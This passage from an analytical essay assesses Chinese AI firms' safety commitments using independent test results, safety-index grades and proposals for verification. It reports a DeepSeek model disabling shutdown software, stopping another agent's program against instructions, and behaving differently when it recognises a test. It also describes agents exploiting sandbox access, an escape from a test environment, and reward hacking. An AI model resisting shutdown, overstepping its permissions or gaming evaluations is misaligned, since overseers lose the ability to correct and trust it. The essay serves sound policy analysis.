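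DeepSeek says it carries out safety assessments and red-teaming throughout development, according to Mint. Outsiders can't confirm this, but they can test the finished product. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released on 17 October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that DeepSeek did not give Fangcun money, free computing power or special access.

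The model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. The rate fell to 2 percent when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. In a long task, the model also stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere with it. It did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including blackmail scenarios.

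Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said in the Global Times article *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that the tests were meant to highlight problems common to large models, not faults specific to DeepSeek. The results support him, since OpenAI's o3 also resisted shutdown much less often when researchers told it to cooperate. Fangcun cautioned that DeepSeek's model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

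These results show that the released model still had a serious weakness. They don't show whether DeepSeek missed it in its own testing or found it and released the model anyway. Neither would break the second commitment, which sets no pass mark.

### Data, infrastructure and incidents

Outsiders know least about the third and fourth commitments, on data and infrastructure. DeepSeek says it uses automatic filters and human reviewers to deal with some problems in its training data, but nobody outside the company can measure how well they work.

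Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, searched Chinese developers' technical papers for security incidents. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville reports that the papers describe agents that exploited network access allowed by their sandboxes (closed environments for running software safely) and sometimes crashed a company's internal systems. No paper describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or caused an incident in another organisation's systems.

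Such an incident may have happened without becoming public. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Regulators may therefore know about failures that outsiders don't, and also about good work, such as a quick report and an effective repair. A private report would be enough to satisfy the fourth commitment.

Companies don't have full control over what they publish, either. Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said that all of them were already public. It later removed the list and said that future findings would appear in state databases. Colville takes this as a sign that disclosure depends on the government even when a company is willing. The risk that attackers will use vulnerabilities justifies some caution, but it is a weak reason to remove a list of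 ones already known.

### Documentation and research

The companies have probably done best on the fifth commitment, which requires them to publish a model's abilities, limits and possible risks. DeepSeek publishes technical reports and a document on how its models work and how it trains them. In that document, it admits that the models may give false information and that it can't fully prevent this. In its guidance on agents, DeepSeek recommends limiting their permissions, isolating complex tasks and asking a person to approve significant operations.

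A general warning about errors seems to meet the wording of the promise, but readers can't tell from it whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

There is also some evidence that companies have kept the sixth commitment, on safety research. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without doing the task as its developers intended. The team concluded that training a model hard towards an imperfect goal inevitably leads to reward hacking. Colville connects reward hacking to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The Qwen paper is therefore relevant to loss of control, even though it deals with coding agents.

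The Future of Life Institute also credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. It says Z.ai has built some safety research into its products.

### What the independent grades measure

The institute's overall grades are much harsher than its comments on particular companies. The table compares the three Chinese companies in the July 2026 index with Anthropic, which got the highest overall grade.

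| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |

Seven experts graded each company in every area, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They each chose how to weight 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The evidence came from public material and a survey, which Z.ai answered. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer it, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, so the experts may have missed work those two companies keep private.

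Z.ai and Alibaba got their best grades for current harms, and DeepSeek's grade there tied for its best. This area covers watermarking, privacy and tests for harmful answers, which are close to what Chinese regulators and CAICT care about. Z.ai and Alibaba did better here than Meta, which got a D-. All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, where the institute looks for tests of dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, and outside testing before release.

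A low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the Chinese commitments, because the institute also considers matters the commitments don't cover, such as military use, whistleblowing and whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores also aren't certificates of how safely a particular model performs. The French company Mistral, which came last, objected that the method doesn't suit its approach to developing models. Like the three Chinese companies, Mistral publishes open models. Its objection is only partly convincing, because a company can't recall an open model if it discovers a danger after release.

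The grades also went down. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported promising signs at some companies below the top three, but also major gaps in their risk assessments and safety frameworks. By July 2026, Z.ai had fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba stayed at D-. The institute had added indicators on serious incidents and military use in the meantime, so worse safety practice may not explain the whole decline.

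### Have the Seoul signatories caught up?

Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments, though they also described compliance worldwide as "patchy". Z.ai, one of the Chinese signatories, should have published a safety framework by February 2025, but the Future of Life Institute still found none in its July 2026 index.

The institute had found none in December 2025 either, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. Z.ai indicated then that it was working on a plan for existential risk. Seven months later, the institute called Z.ai's reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" in this area.

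An indicator sheet that the institute published in November 2025 conflicts with this. It says Z.ai's framework was public and that the company was putting it into practice. The two full reports are more reliable here, especially since one came out eight months later. The sheet attributes some other companies' entries to their survey answers, so Z.ai may have described an unpublished internal document.

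There is less evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI because the institute doesn't grade them. SemiAnalysis included MiniMax in its review and found that no major Chinese developer had published tests across the main frontier risks. The companies could still have safety frameworks, but the lack of published tests makes full compliance with the Seoul commitments unlikely.

Companies outside the small group of leading developers could meet the requirement. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published frameworks from Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada.

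Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach a red line. Outsiders could notice the change because the pledges were public.

### The White House commitments

American companies also have a mixed record on voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed eight commitments the White House first secured in 2023.

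The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For red-teaming, for example, they asked whether a company used internal testers, whether it used external testers and whether the tests covered the listed risks. A company got a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only in July 2024 and so had little time to publish anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI developers, took the top six places. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

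The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. A company that scored zero on securing its model weights may have protected them but kept its measures secret for good reason, and some signatories mostly don't develop models. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

The same method would work for only part of the Chinese text. A yes-or-no question can settle whether a company has named a safety leader, but not whether its risk baseline is "realistic".

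Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as success, suit the kind of company that makes them and allow the public to verify them. They suggest, among other things, that each company report after six months on what it did about each commitment. CAICT came fairly close to this timetable, and did more than the White House, which created no system for monitoring the companies. But CAICT published common practices instead of company-by-company reports, which removed most of the benefit.

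### The case for more than promises

Supporters of the Chinese approach can reply that voluntary promises matter less in China because the state imposes many safeguards itself. The December 2025 index accepted part of this argument. It said binding rules on labelling and incident reporting, along with voluntary national standards, gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators.

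The argument is much weaker for frontier risk because, according to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. Moonshot is an example of the limits of these rules. In September 2026, Mint reported that the company was conducting a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons.

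Official guidance now addresses frontier risk more directly. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released in September 2026, includes preventing loss of control in one of its five principles. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development might exceed human prediction and control. SemiAnalysis notes that the framework still contains no mandatory requirements linked to a model's capabilities.

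Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, wants a different solution. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published in August, Dong (2026) accepts that frontier models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks. But Dong argues that American terms such as "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold" have also become tools of industrial policy that protect certain companies and make export controls look respectable. Beijing can't separate tests based on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, and Washington gets little reassurance from a pledge that no outsider verifies.

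Dong proposes building verification without waiting for trust, as the superpowers did during the Cold War when they monitored each other's weapons with satellites and inspections. Before a model's release, outside testers would check whether it could write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge, deceive and manipulate. After release, the system would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could let a company prove that something happened without revealing its weights or data.

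Dong doesn't discuss the Chinese companies' commitments, but the argument applies to them as much as to American ones. CAICT's July 2025 summaries don't prove that any company did what it promised. Fangcun's tests are closer to what Dong has in mind, because an independent group ran them and published results that DeepSeek might have preferred to keep private. But the tests weren't a condition of release, and DeepSeek had no obligation to act on the results.

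Dong acknowledges that models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test, so verification has to be continuous. Deciding what to verify is harder. A cryptographic record could prove that a company ran a particular test on a particular model, but someone would still have to choose the test and decide which result should stop a launch. Dong expects governments to keep arguing over where to draw these red lines, and proposes that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere work out together which capabilities to test and what evidence to require before deployment.
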